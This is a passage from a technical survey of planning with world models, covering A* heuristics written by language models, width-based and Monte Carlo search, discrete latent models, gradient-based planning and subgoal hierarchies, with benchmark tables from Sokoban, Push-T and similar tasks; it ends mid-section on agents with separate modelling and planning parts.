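A* expands the start, then the two cells with a total of 4, then cells with a total of 6. If it breaks ties in favour of the lower estimate, it reaches the goal after expanding seven or eight cells, compared with up to ten for breadth-first search. The saving is small because the heuristic ignores the wall, so its estimate at the start is 2 when the true distance is 6. With exact distances, A* would expand only the six cells on the path. On an open grid with the goal 20 cells to the right, the simple heuristic is exact, and A* expands 20 cells while breadth-first search expands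 about 700.

A* is guaranteed to find a shortest plan if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) derive admissibility from two simpler conditions: the heuristic is zero at every goal, and no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Any plan has to bring the heuristic from its starting value down to zero, so that starting value can't exceed the plan's total cost.

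In their system, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a heuristic for each domain, a family of tasks that share the same rules. It also writes a proof of the two conditions in the proof language Lean, and a small program checks the proof. In Miconic, for example, a lift has to take passengers to their floors, and the heuristic is

$$h = 2W + R + F.$$

Each of the $W$ waiting passengers still has to board and get out, while each of the $R$ passengers on board only has to get out. $F$ is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. If the lift is on the ground floor and two people on different floors above want to come down to the ground floor, the heuristic gives 6. The shortest plan takes 7 actions, including the trip back to the ground floor, which the heuristic doesn't count.

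Pereira and colleagues ran the same planner with and without these heuristics on 900 tasks from a 2023 planning competition, with five minutes per task. They compared the results with those of Scorpion, a leading planner that derives its own heuristics from each task. The table shows how many tasks each planner solved with a shortest plan.

| | LeanPlan without guidance | LeanPlan with heuristics | Scorpion |
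|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry (90 tasks) | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| Spanner (90 tasks) | 30 | 72 | 30 |
| Transport (90 tasks) | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Sokoban (90 tasks) | 27 | 30 | 31 |
| All ten domains (900 tasks) | 154 | 281 | 221 |

The model was exact in every run, so the whole gain from 154 to 281 came from better search, and every remaining failure was a failure of search. The heuristics also beat Scorpion on three new domains, which the language model can't have seen in public training data, solving 67 of 270 tasks to Scorpion's 51.

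The largest gain was in Spanner, where a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. The heuristic discards any state in which the worker has left too many spanners behind, so the search never continues from it. In Sokoban, the heuristic ignores the other boxes when it estimates how to move one, so it misses how boxes block each other, and it helped solve only three more tasks.

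The guarantee applies only to the model the planner receives. If a learned model shows a gap in a wall that is actually solid, A* will plan through it without violating the guarantee.

### Heuristics written by language models

Many applications can use any plan, not just the shortest. Greedy best-first search suits them better because it ignores the number of moves taken so far and expands the state with the lowest heuristic value. A standard heuristic for it, FF, solves an easier version of the task in which facts never stop being true. In Sokoban, for example, a pushed box would be in both its old cell and its new one. The heuristic value is the length of the plan for this easier task.

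Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write a heuristic for each domain. They asked a model for 25 Python functions per domain, ran each on small training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The test tasks were far larger. In Sokoban, the training tasks had up to 4 boxes and the test tasks up to 79.

A simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks using heuristics written by the language model DeepSeek R1. The same planner solved 243 with the FF heuristic and 120 with breadth-first search. Fast Downward, a planner written in much faster C++ code, solved 324 with the best of its standard heuristics. A bad heuristic from the language model can waste time but can't lead to an invalid plan, because the search still checks every action against the planning model.

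The gains varied by domain. The DeepSeek heuristics solved 66 Blocksworld tasks, while FF solved 24. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles, they solved only 4 tasks to FF's 10. They solved 30 Sokoban tasks, one fewer than FF.

A year later, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, tried to remove almost all of the search. Their planner uses hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower heuristic value and keeps no record of alternatives, so it gets stuck at the first state from which no action lowers the value. They looked for such a state on the training tasks and, whenever they found one, gave it to the language model and asked for a better heuristic.

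One example comes from Blocksworld, where an arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Block 1 stands on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the task is to swap the two upper blocks. The first heuristic gave 4 at the start but 5 after either possible move, because it accounted for the two blocks being in each other's way only once the arm had picked one up. The repaired version accounts for this at the start and gives 6, so either move now lowers the value.

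Hill climbing with the repaired heuristics solved an average of 623 of 900 tasks. Pereira and colleagues also reran the 2025 method with the same newer language model. It solved 573 tasks with greedy best-first search, and FF solved 298. Hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs. All its other failures hit the five-minute limit, including every failure in Sokoban, where it solved 30 of 90 tasks. A heuristic that never leads to a dead end can still take a long time to compute or lead along a very long path.

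Each of these heuristics works for only one domain. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used language models to evolve a heuristic that works for any domain. Over hundreds of rounds, the models rewrote earlier heuristics in C++, and their program kept those that solved more training tasks or solved them faster. The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics and 116 for unguided search. It is a variant of the FF heuristic with extra penalties, although its evolution started from a heuristic that gives no guidance.

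The lead of 16 tasks is modest, and Gestrin and Seipp chose this heuristic partly for its test results, so new tasks might show a smaller difference. Their comparison also illustrates why more accurate estimates don't always help. FF finds some plan for the easier task, while a heuristic called h<sup>+</sup> finds an optimal one. The h<sup>+</sup> estimate is more accurate but takes much longer to compute, and searches using it solved 214 tasks, compared with 350 for FF.

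A planner can use LLM-generated heuristics even when the model is an ordinary program rather than a list of facts and rules. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes such a planner for models written in the programming language Rust, and it matches the best specialised planners in many cases.

### Searching for new facts

Width-based search doesn't use an estimate of the distance to the goal. Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced its basic form, iterated width (IW), in 2012. IW(1) is a breadth-first search that keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that no earlier state contained. IW(2) keeps a state if it contains a new *pair* of facts, and so on.

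On the grid, suppose the facts are the agent's row and column. Starting from the bottom of column 2, IW(1) keeps the cell to the left because column 1 is new, and the cell above because the middle row is new. It discards the cell diagonally above and to the left because that row and column have both already appeared. The search continues along the top row to column 5 and then stops, having kept seven cells. It never reaches the goal at the bottom of column 4, because by then the bottom row and column 4 have each appeared, though never together. IW(2) checks whether the pair of row and column is new, so it finds the goal.

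If the model had instead used facts such as "the agent is in this cell", IW(1) would have found the goal at once. The *width* of a problem is the smallest k for which IW(k) is sure to find a shortest solution. As this example shows, width depends on how the model describes the states.

The number of states that IW($k$) may keep rises steeply with the width $k$. With $n$ facts, IW(1) keeps at most $n$ states, IW(2) about $n^2/2$ and IW($k$) on the order of $n^k$. In the Sokoban room with 50 free cells, 50 facts could represent the worker's possible positions and another 50 the cells that contain a box. IW(1) would then keep at most 100 of the 95 million states, IW(2) about 5,000 and IW(3) about 167,000. These limits don't depend on the number of boxes, but adding boxes can raise the width needed to find a solution. Lipovetzky and Geffner found that most standard benchmark problems have a width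 of one or two if the goal is a single fact.

Iterated width (IW) needs no written rules, only a simulator whose states have parts it can compare. In 2015, Lipovetzky, Ramírez and Geffner tried it on 54 Atari games. They counted each possible value of each of the console's 128 bytes of memory as a fact, which gives 32,768 possible facts. IW(1) performed about as well as UCT. IW(2) would have had to track more than 500 million pairs of facts.

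A learned model could supply the facts that width-based search uses, in place of the memory bytes. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (Bizzaro and Serafini, 2026) describes one such system, VAE-IW, which searches over learned features of the screen. VAE-IW still gets its transitions from the real simulator, so its results can't show how well width-based search works when a model's predictions are wrong.

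### Shallow traps in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the family that includes UCT, requires even less, since it doesn't need to recognise states or compare their parts. When a run leaves the explored part of the tree, the search adds one new state, plays on at random to the end and uses the result to update the averages along the run's path through the tree. MuZero runs a similar search in a learned model.

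A search that averages the outcomes of many lines of play can miss a rare line that leads to disaster. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied this problem in 2010 using *shallow traps*, positions in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. They found that such traps are rare in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. UCT, which relies on averaging, often missed them while searching much deeper lines. Minimax search, which checks every reply to a fixed depth, found them easily.

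Suppose a player considers a move that wins 60% of games when both sides play randomly afterward. The opponent has 30 replies, and one of them forces a win. Whichever of 30 moves the player makes next, one of the opponent's 30 answers ends the game. A minimax search checks all $30^3 = 27{,}000$ continuations and rejects the move. A random game includes both the winning reply and the correct answer only about once in 900 games, which lowers the move's average win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

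UCT should eventually concentrate on the opponent's best reply, but at first, random games through that reply give the player an average score of about 0.58, compared with 0.60 for the other replies. Measuring one reply's average to within 0.02 takes about 600 random games, and there are 30 replies to compare. The search can detect the danger much earlier if it uses a good value estimate instead of random play.

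Traps also exist in problems without an opponent. In Spanner, a worker who walks past a spanner needed later can no longer complete the task, but this becomes apparent only at the end of the path.

### Turning images into states that a search can recognise

For images, the main approach has been to train models whose latent states are lists of bits. Latplan, by Masataro Asai and colleagues, is an early example. It trains on pairs of images taken before and after an action. It encodes each image as bits and learns which bits each kind of action switches on or off. This produces a STRIPS-style description that a standard planner can search.

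Agostinelli and Soltani (2024), in *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search*, started from a system for searching puzzles with known rules, DeepCubeA. It trains a network to estimate the number of moves to the goal by picking random states and improving each estimate from its neighbours:

$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_a \big(1 + h(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. A search then uses the network as its heuristic. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) replaces the single step in this formula with a short search, so that the network learns from longer paths and from the kinds of states that a search visits.

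DeepCubeA needed the rules of the puzzle and could assume a fixed goal. Its successor, DeepCubeAI, learns the rules from images. Agostinelli and Soltani name two obstacles: errors accumulate over many steps, and the search fails to recognise states it has already visited. Rounding the model's output to bits removes both. If the model predicts 0.93 for a bit that should be 1, rounding gives exactly 1, and the next prediction starts from a correct state. The search can then recognise a state by comparing two lists of bits.

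The predictions have to be extremely accurate for this to work. Bizzaro and Serafini use 192 bits to represent a state of one puzzle. If each bit independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a predicted state would be entirely correct 83% of the time, and a 20-step rollout would be correct throughout only 2% of the time. DeepCubeAI's models of Rubik's cube and Sokoban, however, ran for thousands of steps without accumulating any error (Agostinelli and Soltani, 2023, *Learning Discrete World Models for Classical Planning Problems*).

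*Learning Discrete Models for Classical Planning Problems*, an abstract on DeepCubeAI, points out that general planners may fail even with an accurate model if they lack an informative heuristic. DeepCubeAI therefore learns a heuristic from recorded data and the learned model. The heuristic takes the goal as an input, so it works for new goals. With the model and the heuristic, the system solved every test case for Rubik's cube, Sokoban and two other puzzles.

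Many of these models learn their bits by reconstructing the image, which can waste capacity on visual detail. Bizzaro and Serafini replace the reconstruction with penalties on bits that never change or duplicate each other, and they encourage each action to flip only a few bits. They also train the predictor on rounded bits, since it will receive those during a search. On two puzzles, their model produced more accurate states and transitions than models that rely on reconstruction.

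Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, go a step further and extract explicit rules. Their system learns from triples of an image, the name of a high-level action such as a particular pick or placement, and the image that follows. Training has three stages:

1. A network turns each image into a short code. Every distinct code becomes a node in a graph, and every recorded action becomes an edge.
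2. A constraint solver gives each node a list of true and false facts, and each action a rule that states what it requires and what it changes. The rules must permit every recorded action and should reproduce its result. They should also rule out actions that nobody recorded at a node, though the solver may make exceptions.
3. A second network learns to read the facts directly from an image.

To plan, the system reads the facts from a start image and a goal image and runs breadth-first search with the learned rules.

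In a test with photographs of a dinner table, the recorded data covered 71 different arrangements, but the first stage produced 111 nodes because it sometimes gave photographs of the same arrangement different codes. In the second stage, the solver gave duplicate nodes the same facts, which left exactly 71 states. Breadth-first search solved 93.5% of the tasks over the recorded graph and all of them with the learned rules. The search over the recorded graph presumably fails when an image maps to a node that lacks an edge recorded at its duplicate.

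Ajith and Chamzas also ran breadth-first search directly on the codes, using the first network's predictions instead of recorded edges. This search failed quickly on longer tasks. Their adapted version of Latplan also did worse than the learned rules.

In a simulated version of the dinner table with 101 states, the learned rules reproduced every recorded transition, yet success fell on longer tasks. The recordings didn't cover every action in every state, so the rules could permit actions that don't work. When a simulated robot arm carried out the plans, it sometimes left an object between two places, and the system couldn't recover because it had no state for this.

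Breadth-first search can explore 101 states almost immediately. These experiments are therefore a good test of whether a learned model is suitable for search, but they don't test how well the method scales to the number of states in a large Sokoban puzzle.

### Planning with gradients over continuous actions

Lists of bits are of less use when the actions are continuous, as in Push-T. A planner can instead use gradient descent on the actions, since a neural world model is differentiable, but this becomes difficult over a long rollout. The effect of the first action on the last state is a product of one factor per step,

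$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}.$$

If each step multiplies a change by 1.5, the change is about 3,300 times larger after 20 steps, and the planner makes wild adjustments to the early actions. With a factor of 0.7, less than a thousandth of the change is left, so the planner hardly adjusts those actions.

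Engineers have long avoided this problem by treating the intermediate states as free variables. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, adapt the idea to learned models in a planner called GRASP. It fixes the first state at the start and the last at the goal, guesses all the states in between and then reduces the mismatch between neighbours,

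$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $F$ is the world model. Each term involves only one model call, so no gradient has to pass through a long chain, and the computer can evaluate all the terms in parallel. When the sum reaches zero, the states form a valid rollout that ends at the goal.

Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny change to almost any state can make a learned model predict the goal as the next state. An optimiser that is free to adjust the states finds these changes instead of a real path. GRASP therefore blocks the gradient from the model's prediction back to its input state, and adds a term that pulls every predicted state towards the goal.

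The guessed states start near a straight line from start to goal, which may lead through a wall, so GRASP adds random noise that can move them around it. After every 100 iterations, it takes some ordinary gradient steps on a real rollout. Without these steps, success on Push-T with a horizon of 40 fell from 59.0% to 1.6%. Letting the gradient flow through the states lowered it less, to 46.6%.

The next table gives success rates on Push-T over 500 trials per horizon. The planners used a world model trained the same way as DINO-WM and did not replan.

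| Horizon (actions) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 61.4% | 30.2% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 51.0% | 37.6% | 16.4% | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| GRASP | 59.0% | 43.4% | 26.2% | 16.0% | 10.4% |

GRASP was also faster. Its successful plans at a horizon of 50 took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for CEM. At horizons of 10 to 30, GRASP did not succeed more often than CEM, which solved 96.0% of the Push-T tasks at a horizon of 20, compared with 89.2% for GRASP.

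Psenka and colleagues counted a plan as successful if the learned model predicted that it would reach the goal, so a wrong prediction can't turn a successful plan into a failure. CEM's success rate fell from 100% at a horizon of 10 to 2.8% at 80, which is strong evidence that search gets harder with distance, unless the model contains no path to many of the distant goals. Measuring success this way also makes GRASP's advantage harder to interpret. Gradient-based planners tend to drift away from the training data, so some of GRASP's plans might not have moved the real block into place.

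## How do subgoals make the search smaller?

A subgoal is an intermediate state or condition that a planner aims for before the goal, splitting one long search into shorter ones. On the grid with two rooms, the obvious subgoal is the door, which is three moves from the start and three from the goal. The planner then has two sets of 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 sequences to consider instead of 4,096 sequences of six moves. Drawing 300 full plans at random gave it a 7% chance of success. Drawing 150 random three-move plans for each half raises that to about 82%.

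Using the door as a subgoal also corrects the scoring failure from the same example, in which the planner chose to push against the wall. If the planning cost measures the distance to the door instead of the goal, walking to the door has a cost of zero, so the planner chooses it.

### Dividing a long search

Richard Korf worked out the general saving in 1987. With $b$ actions per state, a search $d$ moves deep has $b^d$ sequences to consider. If $k$ evenly spaced subgoals (counting the goal as the last one) divide the route, the planner needs $k$ searches of $d/k$ moves each, so the number falls to about

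$$k\,b^{d/k}.$$

With four actions available at each move, there are $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$, possible 40-move plans. Four subgoals, one every 10 moves, split this into four separate searches with a total of $4 \times 4^{10}$, or about 4.2 million, sequences. The saving is this large because the subgoals divide the exponent, reducing it from 40 to 10.

The formula assumes that the planner gets its subgoals for free. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, restate the analysis for a planner that has to find them. It first solves an abstract version of the problem, which leaves out some of the details, and then uses the steps of the abstract plan as subgoals. Suppose the full plan has $n$ moves, the abstract plan has $\sqrt n$ steps, and both searches have the same branching factor. The total is then

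$$(\sqrt n + 1)\,b^{\sqrt n}.$$

For a plan of 36 moves with four possible actions at each move, subgoals can reduce the search to seven searches of six moves each, or 28,672 sequences instead of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

Adding more levels of abstraction saves more work. A planner can divide a plan of 64 moves into four parts, divide each of those into four, and search four moves deep at every level. That takes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 short searches with 5,376 sequences in total, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, fits this analysis exactly. Leaving out the smallest disk gives an abstract puzzle, leaving out the next smallest gives a more abstract one, and so on. Montgomery and Durfee timed a solver on this puzzle and found that the time grew exponentially without abstraction but linearly with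 the length of the solution when they used abstraction.

### One box at a time

Breadth-first search keeps a record of states, so a formula that counts sequences doesn't apply to it directly, but subgoals can reduce the number of states too. The Sokoban room with 50 free cells and five boxes has about 95 million states. Suppose the planner moves one box at a time to a storage cell and treats the other four as walls. The moving box can be in 46 cells and the worker in any of the remaining 45, which gives

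$$46 \times 45 = 2{,}070$$

states. Five such searches cover at most 10,350 states, about 9,200 times fewer than the whole room. At four model calls per state they take 41,400 calls, slightly less than CEM used for a single decision on Push-T.

Searching over all the boxes together multiplies their numbers of possible positions, while searching over each box separately only adds them. With ten boxes, the room has 411 billion states, but ten searches that each move one box and keep the other nine fixed cover at most 16,400 states in total.

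These figures assume that every box can reach its storage cell while the others stay where they are. In a real puzzle, one box may block the only corridor to another's storage cell, so the planner has to find an order that works. It may also have to decide which box goes to which cell. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible assignments. If the planner tried every combination from scratch, it could expand up to 149 million states, more than a direct search of the whole room.

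### When subgoals get in each other's way

In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) calls subgoals *serialisable* if the planner can achieve them in some order without undoing any it has already achieved. The natural subgoals for Rubik's cube, such as putting individual pieces in place, lack this property. Pieces already in place have to move again to make room for the rest, and every published method that Korf knew of disturbs them along the way.

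Counting the finished pieces doesn't even work as a heuristic. Korf listed all 3,674,160 states of the smaller 2×2×2 cube with their true distances to the solution, which average 8.76 moves. He then tried four simple measures of progress, including the number of pieces in place, and none picked out a group of states even one move closer to the solution than average.

His remedy was to store *macros*, fixed sequences of moves that put one more piece in place, disturbing earlier pieces along the way but restoring them by the end. The number of macros needed is the sum of the possibilities for each piece, whereas the number of states is their product, as with the boxes in Sokoban. Finding all the macros takes about as long as solving one scrambled cube without them, so they save time when there are many cubes to solve.

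Plans built from subgoals can be longer than necessary. Korf proved that, in the worst case, a macro solution is as long as the shortest solution multiplied by the number of subgoals. Ordinary subgoals also lengthen a plan if they lie off the shortest route. For example, a Sokoban worker who stores the boxes one at a time may cross the room more often than one who moves two boxes partway on the same trip.

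Dead ends are more serious, because a planner can achieve a subgoal in a way that makes the rest of the problem impossible. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two subgoals trivially serialisable if every plan for one can be extended into a plan for both. The boxes in Sokoban don't meet this definition, since a plan that stores one box may push another into a corner, where it gets stuck. Even if a good order exists, the planner also has to achieve each subgoal in a way that keeps the remaining ones possible.

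Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, analyse how such problems reduce the saving. A planner can normally search each part between neighbouring subgoals separately, but it has to search interacting parts together. In the 40-move example, two interacting parts would require a search 20 moves deep, increasing the number of sequences from 4.2 million to about a trillion. Uneven spacing also enlarges the search. If three of the four parts took five moves each and the last took 25, the last part alone would have about $10^{15}$ sequences.

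The planner also loses time when an abstract plan has no detailed version, because it must then find another. In experiments with two early hierarchical planners, abstraction made the search faster only where most abstract plans had a detailed version. Elsewhere, it sometimes made the search slower.

### TheoryCoder: a correct model that flat search couldn't use

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a correct model that is not enough without subgoals. The paper's agent, TheoryCoder, has an executable world model, a Python program that the planner can run and search. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes the program from a prompt containing a description of the game, the first state and the results of up to ten random moves.

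Two of the games were Sokoban and Push Boulders 1, a maze where the agent clears poison from its path by pushing the right kind of box into it. In both, GPT-4o's first program was correct and needed no revision on later levels, so any later difficulty came from search.

TheoryCoder searches on two levels:

1. The upper level works with abstract actions, called operators, that people wrote by hand in the style of STRIPS. Fast Downward finds a sequence of operators that leads to the goal.
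2. The lower level takes the operators one at a time. For each one, breadth-first search runs the Python model until it finds a state in which the operator's effects are true.
3. The agent joins the resulting action sequences and carries them out.

Sokoban needs only one operator, which pushes a single box into a hole, so the lower level never has to plan for all the boxes together. The operator's second effect is that no box is stuck. Otherwise, breadth-first search could stop with one box in a hole and another stuck in a corner, and the next search would start from an unsolvable position.

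In Push Boulders 1, the operator moves the agent from one region of the maze to the next through a narrow passage. On the level Ahmed and colleagues describe, this replaces one long search with three shorter ones.

They then removed the subgoals and ran breadth-first search directly on the same Python model, with a 500-second limit. The times are averages over five runs.

| Level | With subgoals | Flat search |
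|---|---|---|
| Sokoban 1 | 24.58 s | no plan within 500 s |
| Sokoban 2 | 0.40 s | 149.70 s |
| Sokoban 3 | 0.13 s | 2.61 s |
| Sokoban 4 | 0.24 s | 0.76 s |
| Sokoban 5 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| Push Boulders 2 | 30.11 s | 432.58 s |
| Push Boulders 3 | 434.89 s | no plan within 500 s |
| Push Boulders 4 | 8.14 s | 59.73 s |

The first level of Push Boulders is missing because it needs no subgoals. Flat search ran out of time on two levels, but the model contained a winning plan for each, since the search with subgoals found one.

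The speedup from subgoals depends heavily on the size of the problem. Subgoals made the search about 370 times faster on the second Sokoban level but only about twice as fast on the fifth. In two other games with small grids, they did not significantly change planning time.

The comparison doesn't measure the effect of subgoals alone. The condition about stuck boxes is human knowledge that the flat search didn't have, and a flat search that discarded unsolvable positions might have been faster. A complete test for stuck boxes would be impractical in general, because it would have to recognise every unsolvable position. By Culberson's result, that is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

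Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the low-level planning itself, using a version of Baba Is You, a game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. They gave o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, up to six attempts at each of 13 levels. With only a description of the game and the current state, it failed five levels. When they also gave it the true transition model and a high-level plan that would win the level, it still failed four. TheoryCoder solved all 13 with seven calls to GPT-4o, a weaker model.

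In the second test, o1 had the right rules and subgoals but couldn't turn them into the right moves. Search may not have been the only problem, because o1 wrote its plans out directly instead of running the transition model as a program, and so could also have mispredicted the results of moves. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the test is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

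### Where do the subgoals come from?

Korf pointed out that reaching any state one step closer to the goal always works as a subgoal, but nobody can recognise such a state without an exhaustive search or a table of all distances. Subgoals save time only if finding them takes less work than the search they replace.

TheoryCoder avoids this problem because people write its operators, but that takes effort for every new game. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, TheoryCoder-2, which has a language model write them. The prompt contains a few simple examples from an unrelated toy problem, such as an "eat" operator that applies to something not yet eaten and makes it eaten. GPT-4o then writes operators for the current game, along with Python functions that check whether the facts in those operators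 are true in a given state.

In a simple labyrinth game, TheoryCoder-2 wrote an operator for moving onto an object, and it later reused it in a maze and in easy Sokoban levels. These levels are a weak test of whether learned subgoals make a search smaller, because every system in the comparison solved them and a language model that planned directly used the fewest tokens. Ahmed and colleagues report that, on harder levels, TheoryCoder-2 solved tasks the other systems could not.

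Another source of subgoals is *bottlenecks*, places that every route between two regions has to pass through, such as the door on the grid and the passages in Push Boulders. A bottleneck is a safe subgoal because requiring a plan to pass through it rules out no route between the regions. However, a person had marked the passages in Push Boulders, and many problems have no bottlenecks. In Push-T, for example, the table is open, so there is no one place the block must pass through.

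A planner can also learn from solved examples to propose subgoals. Subgoal Search, a method from 2021, trains a network to predict states a fixed number of steps closer to the solution. A second network finds the moves to each proposed state, and best-first search chooses which state to continue from. If the first network proposes three states at a time, each ten moves closer, a 40-move problem has 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 sequences of subgoals. This method shifts much of the computation to training, and the search can miss a solution if the network never proposes a state on the way to it. Allowing single moves alongside the subgoals removes this risk but makes the search larger.

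The right distance between subgoals depends on how hard that part of the problem is, so *Fast and Precise* (2022) extends the method with subgoals at several distances. Its planner takes long steps through easy parts and short steps through hard ones.

### Subgoals in latent models

People can't write operators for world models that plan from images or continuous states, because those states aren't lists of facts. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ID-WM, which searches for subgoals with a second world model. This high-level model takes the current state and a vector of random noise and returns a state that the agent could reach within about 25 actions. Different noise vectors give different reachable states, so the noise takes the place of an action. CEM searches for a sequence of five noise vectors whose final predicted state is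 close to the goal. A second CEM search, in an ordinary low-level model, then finds the actions that lead to each subgoal in turn.

Zhou and colleagues compared ID-WM with flat CEM planning in a low-level model. Most of these tests used the simulator's state instead of images. For Push-T, they trained the models both on the recorded data alone and on that data plus shifted and rotated copies.

| | Flat planning | ID-WM |
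|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 97% | 99% |
| Wall | 88% | 100% |
| Push-T, fixed goal | 19% | 100% |
| Push-T, random goals | 21% | 77% |
| Push-T, fixed goal, enlarged data | 10% | 100% |
| Push-T, random goals, enlarged data | 10% | 100% |

The average success rate rises from 41% to 96%, which Zhou and colleagues report as a relative gain of 135%. Nearly all of the gain comes from Push-T, where the goals often took more than 100 actions to reach. With camera images and DINO-WM as the low-level model, flat planning solved 84% of Push-T tasks with goals 25 steps away, 16% at 50 steps and none at 75. ID-WM solved 90%, 60% and 50% at the same distances.

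They attribute the failures of flat planning to compounding error rather than too little search, because success on random goals rose only from 21% to 28% when flat planning could replan three times as often, which gave it about as much computing time as ID-WM. This result doesn't rule out too little search, since extra replanning repeats the same search with 300 samples per round over a plan of 25 model steps. If each step covers five actions, as in DINO-WM, such a plan consists of 250 numbers, five times as many as in the Push-T searches described earlier. In the GRASP experiments, CEM failed on long plans even though the plans only had to succeed in the model's own predictions. Testing flat planning with the true dynamics would show how much of the failure is due to the model.

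A test of different spacings between subgoals doesn't settle this question either. Each row of the next table covers about the same total distance on Push-T, with random goals and an enlarged dataset.

| Model steps per subgoal | Number of subgoals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 6% |
| 2 | 12 | 48% |
| 3 | 8 | 76% |
| 4 | 6 | 86% |
| 5 | 5 | 96% |

The even split did best, as expected from the formula with $\sqrt n$, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test subgoals more than five steps apart. But going from 25 subgoals to five also shortens the chain of high-level predictions from 25 to five, so errors have fewer steps over which to build up.

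Adding a second level doesn't always help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) built Hi-LeWM by adding a second level to LeWorldModel without changing the original model. A network compresses up to 15 consecutive actions into a *macro-action* of 32 numbers, and a high-level predictor estimates the latent state that follows. CEM searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose last predicted state is close to the goal. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal for LeWorldModel's usual planner, and the search for subgoals runs again at intervals.

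The next table gives success rates on Push-T for goals at three distances.

| | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel without subgoals | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, search near recorded behaviour | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

With free search, the subgoals made performance worse at every distance. A small budget can't explain this, because at 50 steps Hi-LeWM used 60,000 high-level rollouts for each set of subgoals and 27,000 low-level rollouts for each action plan, while flat planning used 9,000 per decision.

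To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the subgoals with real later states from the recordings. At 50 steps, success rose from 38.7% to 73.3% with the same low-level planner. So the low-level planner could usually reach good subgoals, and the main problem was that the upper level chose bad ones.

They then compared the predicted states with the recorded ones at two successive subgoals. When the model received the macro-actions from the recording, its squared error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. CEM's macro-actions seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, closer than the recorded ones that had really led there, but their first subgoal was far from anything on the recorded route. The planning cost scores only the last predicted state, even though the agent acts only on the first. In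 that sense, the upper level fails mostly because of how it scores plans, and a larger search could make the failure worse.

To keep CEM near familiar behaviour, Caselli and colleagues encoded action sequences from the training data as macro-actions and restricted CEM to small variations on them. This more than doubled success at 75 steps. At 50 steps, it beat flat planning only when the agent also kept its first list of subgoals instead of choosing new ones along the way. At 75 steps, keeping the first list was worse, probably because the later subgoals were less reliable and the agent could not correct them.

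The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Caselli and colleagues report the best of several planner settings for each distance, and they tried more settings for Hi-LeWM than for flat planning. Free search for subgoals also doesn't always hurt. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it scored 66.7% at 75 steps, compared with 53.3% for flat planning.

Another way to prevent CEM from exploiting the upper level is to stop using CEM there. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) trains a small network to supply the high-level predictor's input for a given goal. The predictor turns that input into a subgoal in one step, so only the low-level planner has to search.

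ID-WM keeps the high-level search but makes the high-level model harder for it to exploit. That model learns to turn ordinary noise into states reached from similar positions in the recorded data, and a penalty discourages CEM from choosing extreme noise. Removing the penalty lowered success. These restrictions may explain why ID-WM gained so much from subgoals while Hi-LeWM with free search did worse with them, but nobody has tested the two under the same conditions. The two methods use different low-level models, and Caselli and colleagues note that a similar hierarchy built on the larger DINO-WM did much better on Push-T than theirs.

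## How are agents with separate modelling and planning parts built?

In most of the experiments so far, the planner started with a world model that people had written or trained beforehand. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to build the model while it acts. When a plan fails or it can't find one, the agent has to decide whether to repair the model or search for longer. Many such agents now work like TheoryCoder, in which a language model writes the world model as a program.

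### The loop, step by step

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, and Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe agents for small video games that come without instructions. Both agents go through the same steps:

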